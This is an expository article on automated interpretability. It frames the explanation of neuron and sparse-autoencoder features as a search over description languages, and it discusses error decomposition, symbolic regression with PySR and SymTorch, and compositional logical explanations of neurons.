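# Explaining the parts of a neural network as a search among possible descriptions

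## What it means to search for an explanation of a unit

Automated interpretability uses software, usually a language model, to describe what the individual parts of a neural network respond to. A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. Training adjusts the constants in those computations until the final output is good. Nobody decides what each intermediate number should stand for, so researchers have to find out afterwards by watching how the number changes across many inputs and proposing a description that fits.

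### Units, features and probing sets

A *unit* is any component whose output someone wants to explain, and its *activation* is the number it outputs on a given input. The simplest unit is a neuron, one of the intermediate numbers that a layer computes, but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows any function that takes the network's input and returns a single number. Some researchers treat a whole layer as the function to explain. Many methods reduce the activation to whether or not the unit fires, using a cut-off set by convention. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron in a language model as firing whenever its activation is positive, while *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) counted only the highest 0.5 per cent of each neuron's activations in an image network.

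A neuron that fired whenever the text contained the word "blue", and only then, would be easy to describe. Many neurons are instead *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. When Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons of their image network by hand, they judged 31 per cent to be polysemantic. The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to track than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron ends up serving many concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition to its definition of polysemanticity, requiring that changing the neuron's activation also affect the network's behaviour with respect to each concept. Most methods for describing units don't test this condition, because they are based only on which inputs make the unit fire.

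Researchers often respond to polysemantic neurons by explaining the *features* of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead. An SAE is a second network trained on the activity of one layer. Its encoder turns the layer's list of numbers into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The entries in this longer list are the features. The decoder rebuilds the original list by adding up one fixed direction for each non-zero entry, scaled by the size of that entry. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes having many entries active at once, in the hope that each entry will represent a single concept. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *DECODE* that under 1 per cent of features are active on a typical input. They illustrate what a feature might pick out with one that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" and another that fires on misspellings such as "freind" and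 "recieve".

This hope is only partly borne out. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features accounting for most of the activity were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. So even after the switch from neurons to features, a unit may have no tidy description.

Researchers can't observe a unit on every possible input, so they use a sample, the *probing set*, both to see what the unit does and to check descriptions of it. The choice of sample matters because many units fire very rarely. Zhang and Wang give the hypothetical example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 per cent of the text. A random sample could easily contain neither, leaving no positive case to test a description against.

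### Why researchers automated the work

For years people described units by hand, reading the inputs that activated each unit most and looking for what they had in common. That works for a few dozen neurons, but a typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to Kim and colleagues. Studies that rely on manual inspection tend to stop at around a hundred features.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. According to the summary in Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and, for each neuron, showed GPT-4 the 20 texts with the highest activations, along with those activations. GPT-4, acting as the *explainer*, wrote a short description. A language model acting as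 the *simulator* then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each word of some text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

OpenAI, which did the work, released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, and a little over 1,000, roughly one neuron in 300, reached 0.8 or more. The method still spread because it was the first that could cover a whole language model. Researchers soon moved it from neurons to SAE features, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies a similar pipeline to millions of them.

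A low score, say 0.2, can have several causes. GPT-4 may have missed a good description that a person would have spotted, the 20 texts may have been unrepresentative, or perhaps no short English phrase fits the neuron. Kim and colleagues object that a single low score doesn't separate failures of the feature from failures of the explainer, and they bring people back into the process to tell the two apart. It also helps to define precisely what the explainer was supposed to find.

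### The search problem

Every method of this kind has the same ingredients. There is a unit f and a probing set D. There is a *description language* L, meaning the set of all explanations the method is able to state, whether these are entries in a list of concepts, logical formulas, equations or English sentences. A *score* S says how well a candidate explanation e matches the unit's activations on the probing set. And there is a search procedure, which examines some of the candidates in L and returns one. The ideal answer is the candidate that makes

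S(f, e; D)

as large as possible. Often the method subtracts a penalty for complexity, so that a long description has to earn its length. This is standard in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that is short and fits a set of data.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the task in this form, without the penalty, and observe that it is roughly the reverse of machine learning. Explaining a unit means searching for a human concept that reproduces the behavior of a fixed piece of the network, whereas training means searching for a network that reproduces fixed human labels. The comparison is useful because learning theory already has terms for what can go wrong.

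Methods that look quite different can be described as different choices of L, S and search. In Bills and colleagues' method, the language is short English, the score is a correlation, and the search consists of asking GPT-4 for a description and sometimes asking it to revise. Network Dissection, an older method for image networks, uses a fixed list of labelled concepts as its language and scores every one. Mu and Andreas extended that language to logical formulas, which join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their 1,105 concepts give about 610,000 pairs joined by AND alone, so scoring every formula was impractical. They instead used beam search, which builds formulas piece by piece and keeps only the few best at each step.

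For units that either fire or do not, the most common score in this line of work is *intersection over union* (IoU):

IoU = (inputs where unit and description both hold) ÷ (inputs where at least one holds)

IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Oikarinen and colleagues use six animal pictures to show why the ratio is defined this way. Their example neuron fires on the three pictures that show pets, two dogs and a cat. If the score were just the share of firing inputs that the description covers, "animal" would do as well as "pet", since it covers all three. If it were just the share of described inputs on which the neuron fires, "dog" would also get full marks. IoU penalizes descriptions that are too broad or too narrow, giving "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

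IoU deliberately excludes inputs where the unit does not fire and the description does not apply. If a unit fires on 0.5 per cent of inputs, the description "never fires" is correct 99.5 per cent of the time, but its IoU is 0.

### An example with sixteen inputs

Suppose there are only sixteen possible inputs, all snippets of text, and a unit fires on inputs 1 to 4. The description language has three concepts, none of which holds on inputs 13 to 16.

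| Description | Holds on | Both hold | At least one holds | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour word | 1–8 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| political text | 1–4, 9–12 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| the word "party" | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |

If an explanation has to be a single concept, the best available is "the word 'party'", with an IoU of 0.6. It is wrong about input 4, where the unit fires but the word is missing, and input 5, where the word is present but the unit doesn't fire. Searching longer would not help, because the language contains no better single concept. If explanations can join two concepts with AND, "colour word AND political text" holds on inputs 1 to 4 and nowhere else, which gives it an IoU of 1. The unit fires on colour words in political writing, which no single concept in the language can express.

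### Three sources of error

The missing 0.4 in the one-concept case is an *approximation error*, the shortfall that remains even for the best explanation in the language. Statisticians have long paired this term with *estimation error*, the loss from choosing on the basis of a finite sample. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet added *optimization error*, the loss from a search that stops before it reaches the best-scoring candidate. They were considering training on very large datasets, where finding the exact optimum takes too long and may not be worthwhile, since the sample only approximates the full population.

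Their decomposition carries over to explanations with little change. Write S(e) for a candidate's score over all inputs, as opposed to its score on the probing set, and name three candidates:

- e₁ has the highest score over all inputs of anything in the language.
- e₂ has the highest score on the probing set.
- e₃ is what the search returned.

Then

1 − S(e₃) = [1 − S(e₁)] + [S(e₁) − S(e₂)] + [S(e₂) − S(e₃)]

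with approximation, estimation and optimization error in that order. The sum telescopes: S(e₁) and S(e₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are. (Bottou and Bousquet state it for losses instead of scores, and average over random draws of the sample.)

Starting from a perfect score of 1 is more reasonable here than in ordinary machine learning, where noise in the labels can prevent any predictor from being perfect. The input fully determines a unit's activation, so a sufficiently complete description could in principle match it on every input.

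The one-concept language illustrates all three terms if the probing set contains only inputs 1 to 5, 9, 10 and 13. On those eight inputs, "colour word" scores 0.8, "political text" 0.67 and "the word 'party'" 0.6. A search that tries all three descriptions will return "colour word", which scores only 0.5 over all sixteen inputs. The total shortfall of 0.5 consists of 0.4 from the language, 0.1 from the sample and none from the search.

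Suppose a less thorough search never tries "colour word" or "political text" and returns "the word 'party'". This explanation scores worse on the probing set but better over all sixteen inputs, where it scores 0.6. The optimization error is therefore 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which exactly cancels the estimation error. *Excess Risk Decomposition* (Rosenberg, 2018) makes the general point that a search that misses the optimum must do worse on the sample but can by chance do better elsewhere. Approximation and estimation error can never be negative, because e₁ is by definition the best explanation the language can express.

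A richer language never raises the approximation error, but it can still lead to a worse result, as Rosenberg's worked example shows. The task is to classify points in a square with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The depth of a tree corresponds to the size of the language. Going from depth 4 to depth 8 cuts the approximation error from 0.025 to 0.002. But with 1,024 training points, the depth-8 tree he obtained made more mistakes than the depth-4 one, 16.2 per cent against 14.4, because estimation and optimization error together had tripled. With 8,192 points, the deeper tree's error rate fell to 12.1 per cent. A complexity penalty manages the same tradeoff by discouraging long descriptions without banning them.

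Rosenberg could calculate the approximation error only because he had invented the problem and knew the right answer. Even then, he reported estimation and optimization error as a single sum. These errors are usually even harder to measure for real units, but there is some indirect evidence. OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations of GPT-2's neurons than GPT-4 did. Both wrote in English, so GPT-4 failed to produce better explanations that the language allowed, which suggests optimization error. Scores also rose when OpenAI trained the subject model with a different activation function (the step that turns a neuron's summed input into its output). This changed the units but not the language or the explainer.

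The formula has no separate term for a unit that lacks a short description. To explain its own low scores, OpenAI suggests that some neurons may be too polysemantic to summarize, or may represent concepts that people have no words for. Either problem would show up as approximation error, as would a description language that merely lacks a useful word. In the example with sixteen inputs, no one-concept description could capture the unit, but adding "political colour" to the list of concepts gives it an exact one. If even the best description in one language scores low, that is therefore weak evidence that the unit itself is complicated. The evidence is stronger if short descriptions keep failing in languages with quite different vocabularies.

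Mu and Andreas ran into this ambiguity with real neurons. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, so the larger language clearly helped, but most of the gap to 1 remained. They suggest that the rest might come from noisy activations, neurons that misclassify their inputs, or concepts missing from the labelled data. Beam search examines only a small part of the space, so the search may also have missed a better formula.

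### More than one best answer

The analysis so far concerns how high the returned explanation scores. Whether it is the only explanation with that score is a separate question, called *identifiability*. Bottou and Bousquet set this question aside by assuming that each of their optima is unique. When Yan and colleagues prove guarantees about recovering the right concept, they assume that it scores higher than every other concept by some fixed margin.

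Ties are easy to produce. If the probing set consists of inputs 1 to 4 and 13 to 16, then "colour word", "political text" and their conjunction all score 1, and even a flawless search would have no grounds for preferring one of them. Yan and colleagues describe a case where this sort of confusion would be dangerous, in which researchers believe a neuron in a chest X-ray model detects lung opacity, but it actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. If the images with opacity in the probing set were exactly the ones from that hospital, the two descriptions would score the same. Images from a second hospital would separate them, just as inputs 5 to 12 separate "colour word" from "political text". But if two descriptions agree on every possible input, no probing set can separate them.

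## Symbolic regression and its use on network components

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form of equation, such as a straight line, and fits only the constants. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. Kepler did this by hand when he used about thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations to find that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. The automated version has a language of formulas, a score and a search, the same parts as a method for explaining units. It is also easier to check, because researchers can generate data from a formula they know and see whether the search returns that formula.

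### Formulas as trees

The user first chooses a set of operators, such as +, ×, sine and 1/x. The description language consists of every formula that these operators can build from the input variables and numerical constants. Most programs store a formula as a tree whose tips are variables or constants and whose other nodes are operators. For example, 2.5x + sin(y) is a tree with six nodes: +, ×, 2.5, x, sin and y. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a widely used open-source program that measures a formula's complexity by counting its nodes. Users can change this, for instance by making a sine count as three nodes. Cranmer argues that the simplest formula is the one its user finds easiest to interpret, which depends on the field.

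The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their size. The longest target formula in a standard benchmark of physics equations, written as a tree, has 40 nodes. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, estimate that there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label the nodes of that tree, not counting trees of other shapes.

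Allowing constants to be any real number makes the search even harder, because the set of formulas up to a given size becomes infinite. With only operators, variables and a few whole numbers, that set is finite. PySR therefore searches for a shape such as a·x + b·sin(y) and uses a standard numerical optimizer to tune a and b.

A longer formula can nearly always fit the data a little better, so PySR doesn't return a single winner. It keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity, a list called the *Pareto front*. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, give an example from a network that had learned how particles move under an inverse-square force. These are some of the entries, with a, b, c and d standing for fitted constants:

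| Complexity | Best formula found | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 0.0888 |
| 12 | a·Δx/r³ + b | 0.0687 |
| 14 | a·m₂·Δx/r³ + b | 0.0513 |
| 16 | a·m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ + b | 0.0260 |
| 18 | a·m₂(Δx + cΔy)/r³ + b | 0.0128 |
| 20 | a(m₂ + d)(Δx + cΔy)/r³ + b | 0.0125 |

Here m₂ is the mass of the other particle, Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations, and r is the distance. In any given direction, Δx is proportional to r, so Δx/r³ falls off as 1/r², which is the correct law.

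To choose one formula from the front, PySR calculates how much the logarithm of the error falls for each node added:

score = −log(error ÷ previous error) ÷ (complexity − previous complexity)

Going from 16 nodes to 18 halves the error, for a score of 0.35. Going from 18 to 20 barely changes the error, for a score of 0.01, so PySR picks the formula with 18 nodes.

This rule of thumb can select a poor formula. Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to the answers that a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave when asked to multiply two three-digit numbers. The correct formula, x₀x₁, was on the front, but the rule selected x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)). They take the difference as a sign of systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. However, the extra fraction is small for most values of x₀ and very large for a few, so it could equally be fitting individual wrong answers.

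### One round of evolution in PySR

PySR searches by *genetic programming*. It maintains a population of formulas, makes altered copies of the better ones and repeats. With the default settings that Cranmer lists, there are 40 separate populations of 1,000 formulas, which all start out as random formulas with three nodes, such as 3.2 + x₁. Each population then goes through the following steps many times:

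1. PySR draws 12 formulas at random and ranks them. It picks the best with probability 0.9, and otherwise moves on to the next best and tries again.
2. It copies the winner and makes a random change. It may alter a constant, swap one operator for another, add a node or replace a whole branch. About one time in a hundred it instead takes two winners and exchanges branches between them, which is called *crossover*.
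3. It decides whether to keep a mutated copy. Changes that improve the fit do well here, but a change that makes the fit worse can also survive, especially early in the round.
4. The new formula takes the place of the oldest one in the population.

Cranmer chose to discard the oldest formula instead of the worst because this stops a population from settling too early on a formula that merely had a good start. The ranking in the first step serves a similar purpose by penalizing formulas whose complexity is already common in the population, so the search keeps working on both short and long formulas.

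After 300,000 of these steps, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically, tunes their constants and updates the front. It also copies some formulas between populations before the next round. Simplifying more often would hinder the search, because PySR can reach some good formulas only through redundant ones. For example, x·x − x·x simplifies to 0, but changing one x to y gives x·x − x·y.

None of this guarantees that PySR will find the best formula of a given size, so there can still be optimization error. The general problem is NP-hard, and practical methods all rely on shortcuts.

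### Fitting formulas to parts of a network

Symbolic regression began as a way of analysing measurements. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) applied it to parts of trained *graph networks*, a type of neural network suited to systems of interacting particles. For each pair of particles, a small network takes in the properties of both and outputs a list of numbers, called a message. The graph network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second small network converts the total into a predicted acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass.

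Training rewarded only accurate accelerations, so nothing told the network to use forces as its messages. Yet there is a mathematical reason to expect them if each message has as many components as space has dimensions. Ignore mass, and let N be the function that turns the summed messages into the net force. With a single neighbor, the force is N(e₁). With two neighbors the forces add, so

N(e₁ + e₂) = N(e₁) + N(e₂)

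This makes N linear. If messages and forces have the same number of components, N is also invertible, so each message must be the true force up to a linear change such as a rotation. With 100 components per message, N isn't invertible and the argument fails.

The experiments mostly agreed. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, the true force accounted for 99.3 per cent of the variation in the messages when they had two components, and 0.4 per cent when they had 100. Penalizing large messages also worked for this force, but it failed for charged particles. When the messages were compact, the researchers usually recovered the correct law by symbolic regression. For example, for particles joined by springs they obtained a formula very close to (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which is the correct law for a spring of length 1, measured along one slanted direction.

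Splitting the network into parts also makes the search far smaller. Suppose the true relationship is f(Σg(x)), with N candidate formulas for f and N for g. Given only the original inputs and final outputs, the search can't score a formula for g without also choosing one for f, so it must cover N² combinations. A trained graph network provides the values in between, so the search can fit each function separately, which takes 2N candidates. In an example from Cranmer and colleagues, each function has a billion candidates, and the total falls from 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10⁹.

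The researchers also tried a problem with no known answer. A graph network learned to predict how much excess matter surrounds a clump of dark matter in a simulated universe, and symbolic regression turned the network into a new formula. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. In a second test, the researchers left the densest fifth of the clumps out of training. On these, the network's error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089.

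### SymTorch and its three steps

SymTorch turns this approach into a general tool for networks written in PyTorch, a standard deep learning library. It first records a component's inputs and outputs while the network runs on sample data, then uses PySR to fit a separate formula to each output. The user picks formulas from the front, and SymTorch replaces the component with them. The rest of the network can then continue training. Researchers can also check whether the whole network still works with the formulas in place, which they can't tell from a correlation score.

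Tan and colleagues repeated the force-law experiments with four forces and five ways of training the graph network. There were two message components to explain for each force, so each training method could yield eight correct formulas. Networks with two-component messages yielded all eight. So did networks whose messages started with 100 components and lost the least active ones during training, a method that doesn't require knowing the right number beforehand. Networks that kept all 100 components yielded four. (These counts include some formulas with a small extra constant or with one direction missing.)

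The networks that kept all 100 components predicted accelerations about as well as those that lost some, with errors for charged particles of 18.2 and 19.4 respectively. All the searches used the same operators and settings, so the difference in search results comes from what the components had learned. Two networks can therefore perform equally well even when only one contains a component with a short description.

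Even the successful formulas didn't always describe a force. For the laws that depend on mass, the formulas didn't include the mass of the particle receiving the message. Tan and colleagues explain that the message network had probably learned accelerations, so the second network only passed on the total. The final predictions are the same whether the message network learns forces or accelerations.

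#### Recovering an equation in unfamiliar coordinates

The Lorenz system is a set of three equations known for chaotic behavior, in which tiny differences in the starting point grow rapidly:

ẋ = 10(y − x)
ẏ = x(28 − z) − y
ż = xy − 2.7z

Tan and colleagues simulated it and hid the three variables by mixing them at random into ten. They then trained a network to compress the ten numbers back to three, predict the rates of change with a small inner network, and expand the result to ten again. The first of the three formulas that they recovered from the inner network was

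(11.59 − 0.14x₂)(x₂ − x₀) + (0.82x₁ + 4.16)(0.50x₂ + 0.61x₀ + x₁ + 7.09) − 34.48

This looks nothing like the original, largely because nothing in training favored the original x, y and z. Any linear mixture of them would work as well, and most mixtures give longer equations. When the researchers converted the results back to the original coordinates, the formulas traced the familiar two-lobed shape of the Lorenz system. But the other two formulas contain small cubic terms, which no linear change of coordinates could produce from the Lorenz equations, so some of the difference from the original must be error in the network or the fit.

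The length of a unit's description depends on the variables available. A unit may seem to have no short description only because it is being described in the wrong variables. Researchers who switch from neurons to SAE features are in effect betting that better variables exist.

The formulas fitted the original trajectory less closely than the inner network had, but their predictions over 200 new trajectories were substantially better. The dark matter formula also outperformed its network on unfamiliar data. This is useful to a scientist studying the world, but it's a drawback for explaining a network, because a formula that is right where the network is wrong doesn't describe what the network does.

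#### Replacing layers of a language model

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, alternates between attention, which moves information between words, and blocks called *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), which process each position separately. Tan and colleagues tried to replace MLPs in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 layers. Each MLP takes in 1,536 numbers and outputs 1,536, far too many for symbolic regression. They therefore compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8 using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. PySR then searched for eight formulas in 32 variables, one for each output.

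To find out which step made the model's predictions worse, they compared the formulas with two alternatives. One kept the original MLP but compressed its inputs and outputs in the same way, and the other skipped the MLP. They measured each one's effect with *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The unmodified model's perplexity was about 10.8.

| MLPs replaced | Added perplexity: formulas | Compression only | MLP skipped |
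|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |

When one MLP is replaced, compression accounts for essentially all of the loss. Tan and colleagues conclude that dimensionality reduction is the main obstacle and that the symbolic fit adds little further loss. This was true of most layers when they tested them one at a time, but not of the second layer, where compression alone raised the model's perplexity by 4.8, while compression and formulas together raised it by 1,982.

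Replacing the MLP with formulas does little harm to the model's performance, but this doesn't mean that the formulas explain the MLP. Skipping the block entirely worsens performance by only 0.57, and the formulas recover about a fifth of that. Most of what this MLP contributed seems to have been lost in compression, and the formulas only had to imitate the remainder. Their variables are also directions chosen by PCA, which have no obvious meaning. The experiment was meant to make the model faster, and one replacement raised its speed by 2.4 per cent.

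### A transformer that predicts orbits

Graph networks for particles have the structure of the answer built in. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer would learn Newton's law without that structure in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it only sequences of positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

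The researchers then trained it further to output the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and used PySR to find a formula for its outputs in terms of the two masses and the distance. They did this five times with different samples of 1,000 points. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². One sample gave F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), another gave F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and the other three gave different formulas.

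This could have been a failure of PySR, so Vafa and colleagues ran a control. They replaced the transformer with a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and based its answer on the two most similar cases in its training data. The operators, search settings and sample sizes stayed the same, and only the function being explained changed. PySR recovered Newton's law all five times, so the language could express the law and the search could find it in a sample of this size.

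Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. Other tests support their broader claim that it isn't organized around Newtonian mechanics. When they retrained the model on 100 small datasets based on simple functions of the true state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The five formulas are weaker evidence about what the transformer does instead, because only the sample changed between runs, not the transformer. A more likely explanation is that no short formula in the masses and the distance fits its answers well, though this is an inference. Many poor candidates would then score about the same, and chance differences between the samples would determine which one PySR returned. In the previous section's terms, a large approximation error would make the search very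 sensitive to estimation error. The transformer never received the masses as inputs, so there was little reason to expect a simple formula that used them.

Other variables may have been the right ones. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained smaller transformers on simplified orbits and tested whether a weighted sum of their activations could recover various physical quantities. When a transformer received only the two latest positions as input, the weighted sum recovered forces almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it received 100 positions, the R² for forces fell to about 0.9, but the R² for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse was about 0.998. The transformer with 100 positions had apparently learned Kepler's approach of fitting an ellipse and continuing the curve, a compact description that a search for force laws alone would have missed.

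Liu and colleagues trace the failure of Vafa and colleagues' transformer to the way it received positions, as 7,000 separate symbols for each coordinate, with no indication of which were neighbors. Its internal map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it had learned ellipses. Their method also requires the researcher to know in advance which quantity to look for, a limitation that symbolic regression is meant to avoid.

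### How far the analogy goes

A researcher explaining a unit can run it on as many inputs as they like, whereas an astronomer has to work with whatever observations exist. Tan and colleagues studied a network that had learned how heat spreads along a rod from ten data points, plus a penalty for breaking the heat equation. They ran it on 5,000 more points and recovered the formula e^(−1.981t) sin(3.144x), where the exact solution is e^(−1.974t) sin(πx). But units deep inside a network normally receive only certain combinations of inputs, so a formula fitted to arbitrary combinations may describe behavior that never occurs.

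The astronomer also has to deal with measurement noise. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the field's main challenges because it can lead to spurious or overcomplicated formulas. A unit's activations have no measurement noise, but if a formula uses only three of the unit's 1,536 inputs, the effects of the other 1,533 will look much like noise. This is again an inference, and it suggests that exact activations help less than one might expect.

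The analogy with physics weakens as the number of inputs grows. Physics problems typically involve a handful of variables, and Bartlett and colleagues suggest that other methods may be more suitable when there are many interrelated ones. Some large problems can be split into smaller ones. If f(u, v) = g(u) + h(v), then the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂u∂v is zero everywhere, and a program that detects this can look for g and h separately. Ibata and colleagues built a system around tests of this kind and recovered all 120 equations in the physics benchmark from noiseless data, which no one had done before. The same tests could in principle apply to units made from smooth functions, whose derivatives a computer can calculate exactly, but they would help only if the unit could be split in this way.

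That benchmark also shows the most serious difference. Each of its 120 targets is a formula that the language can express, so the approximation error is zero by design and a perfect score is always possible. Bartlett and colleagues advise using symbolic regression when there is reason to expect a concise relationship. Centuries of experience give physicists such a reason. There is no comparable reason to expect one in a neuron, because training rewards good predictions whether or not the individual parts are simple. Tan and colleagues warn that a network may spread a single function over many components, each computing a fragment that means little by itself. In the force-law experiments, a short law had generated the data, and the design of the most reliable networks all but forced one component to learn it. Neither condition is guaranteed for a typical neuron in a language model.

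A component with no short formula overall may still have one over a small region of its inputs. SymTorch's SLIME method fits a formula to a model's behavior around one chosen input. On eight standard datasets, its formulas matched the model more closely on average than the more common straight-line approximations. However, each formula applies only near its own input. Tan and colleagues used SLIME to explain five predictions from a model of Californian house prices and got five different formulas.

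## Description languages and what each can express

A researcher explaining a neuron chooses a description language by picking a list of concepts, a grammar or a style of prompt, just as a physicist chooses the operators for symbolic regression. The languages in use range from a list of about a thousand labels to unrestricted English. They can be ranked only roughly by expressive power, because some simpler languages can state things that richer ones can't.

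### Single concepts

The smallest language is a list of labels, in which each description is a single label, such as "crosswalk". *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) takes its labels from Broden, a collection of images labelled for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and eleven colours, mostly pixel by pixel. The program enlarges a unit's grid of activations to the size of the image, keeps the top 0.5 per cent of activations, and computes the IoU between the region they cover and the region marked with each of the 1,197 labels. A unit counts as a detector for its best label if the IoU is above a low threshold of 0.04.

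Because the program tries every label, a poor description must come from something other than optimization error. To help identify the cause, Bau and colleagues took units of an image network for which people had already agreed on a description, and asked raters whether various phrases fitted the image patches that activated each unit most. In the fifth layer, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the program's labels and 91 per cent of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent and 82 per cent. Since people could describe these early units, the units weren't the problem. Bau and colleagues attribute the gap to Broden, whose colours and textures suit only a minority of the early units. They also warn that a unit will score badly if its concept is missing from the list, even if a person would easily understand it.

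A single label is also no use for a polysemantic unit, and its usefulness depends on what counts as a unit. Bau and colleagues rotated a layer at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer carried exactly the same information but had detectors for 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts.

### Logical formulas

Mu and Andreas's grammar combines such labels, or whole formulas, with AND, OR and NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Lengthening a description can change its meaning. The best single-concept label for unit 106 of their image network is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula adds concepts such as pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, excludes football fields, and raises the IoU to 0.17. The unit apparently detects sports fields in general.

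In practice, methods of this kind search a narrower language than the grammar allows. Each concept appears at most once, and each new concept attaches to the whole formula so far. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give the number of such formulas. With c concepts, m connectives and at most n concepts per formula, it is

Σ mᵏ⁻¹ × c(c − 1)…(c − k + 1), summed over k = 1 to n

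With 1,105 concepts and three connectives (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are 3.7 million formulas of up to two concepts, 12 billion of up to three, and about 5 × 10³⁴ of up to ten. These counts include some duplicates, such as "A OR B" and "B OR A".

Formulas built by adding one concept at a time can't accurately describe some ordinary units. Describing a unit that fires on red cars and on white dogs requires "(red AND car) OR (white AND dog)". Adding these concepts in order gives "((red AND car) OR white) AND dog", which excludes the red cars. Mu and Andreas also left out spatial relations such as ABOVE, so their language can't single out lamps that hang above tables.

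A formula can sometimes describe a concept that the vocabulary has no word for. Mu and Andreas found a neuron described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. Of the 88 neurons they judged to have a meaningful description, 28 were like this, with one visual idea behind a list of unrelated words. A person had to spot the idea in each case. A program that judged polysemanticity by the words alone would have called these neurons polysemantic only because the vocabulary lacked the right label.

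A formula with a high score may still not make sense. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using words and parts of speech as concepts. One neuron's formula reached an IoU of 0.586, far above typical scores for the image network. The formula required the first sentence to contain a noun and the second not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Most pairs of sentences meet those conditions, and Mu and Andreas labeled the neuron "unclear".

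### The threshold is part of the language

Both methods apply their cut-off before the search begins, so the descriptions can only cover the unit's strongest responses, whatever the grammar. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) shows a neuron whose highest activations come from snow and skiing and whose lower ones come from dog-like animals. With a cut-off at the top 0.5 per cent, including the dogs in a formula would lower its score.

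To find out how much this matters, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of an image network to zero and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2 per cent of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect, and the top 10 per cent for 31 per cent. A neuron's effect on an image in the top 0.2 per cent was seven or eight times its average effect, but there are too few of these images to contribute much to the total.

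One remedy is to describe several ranges of activation separately. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sort a unit's non-zero activations into five clusters, from weakest to strongest, and search for a three-concept formula for each. Some units are consistent across clusters. Neuron 455 responds to streets in every range, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises, whereas neuron 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

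La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85 per cent to be polysemantic, compared with the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas found using only the top activations. The new standard is stricter, since all five of a unit's formulas have to be related for it not to count as polysemantic, and they acknowledge that the judgement is subjective. Still, the difference is large enough that a figure for how many neurons are polysemantic is hard to interpret without the activation cut-off used to produce it.

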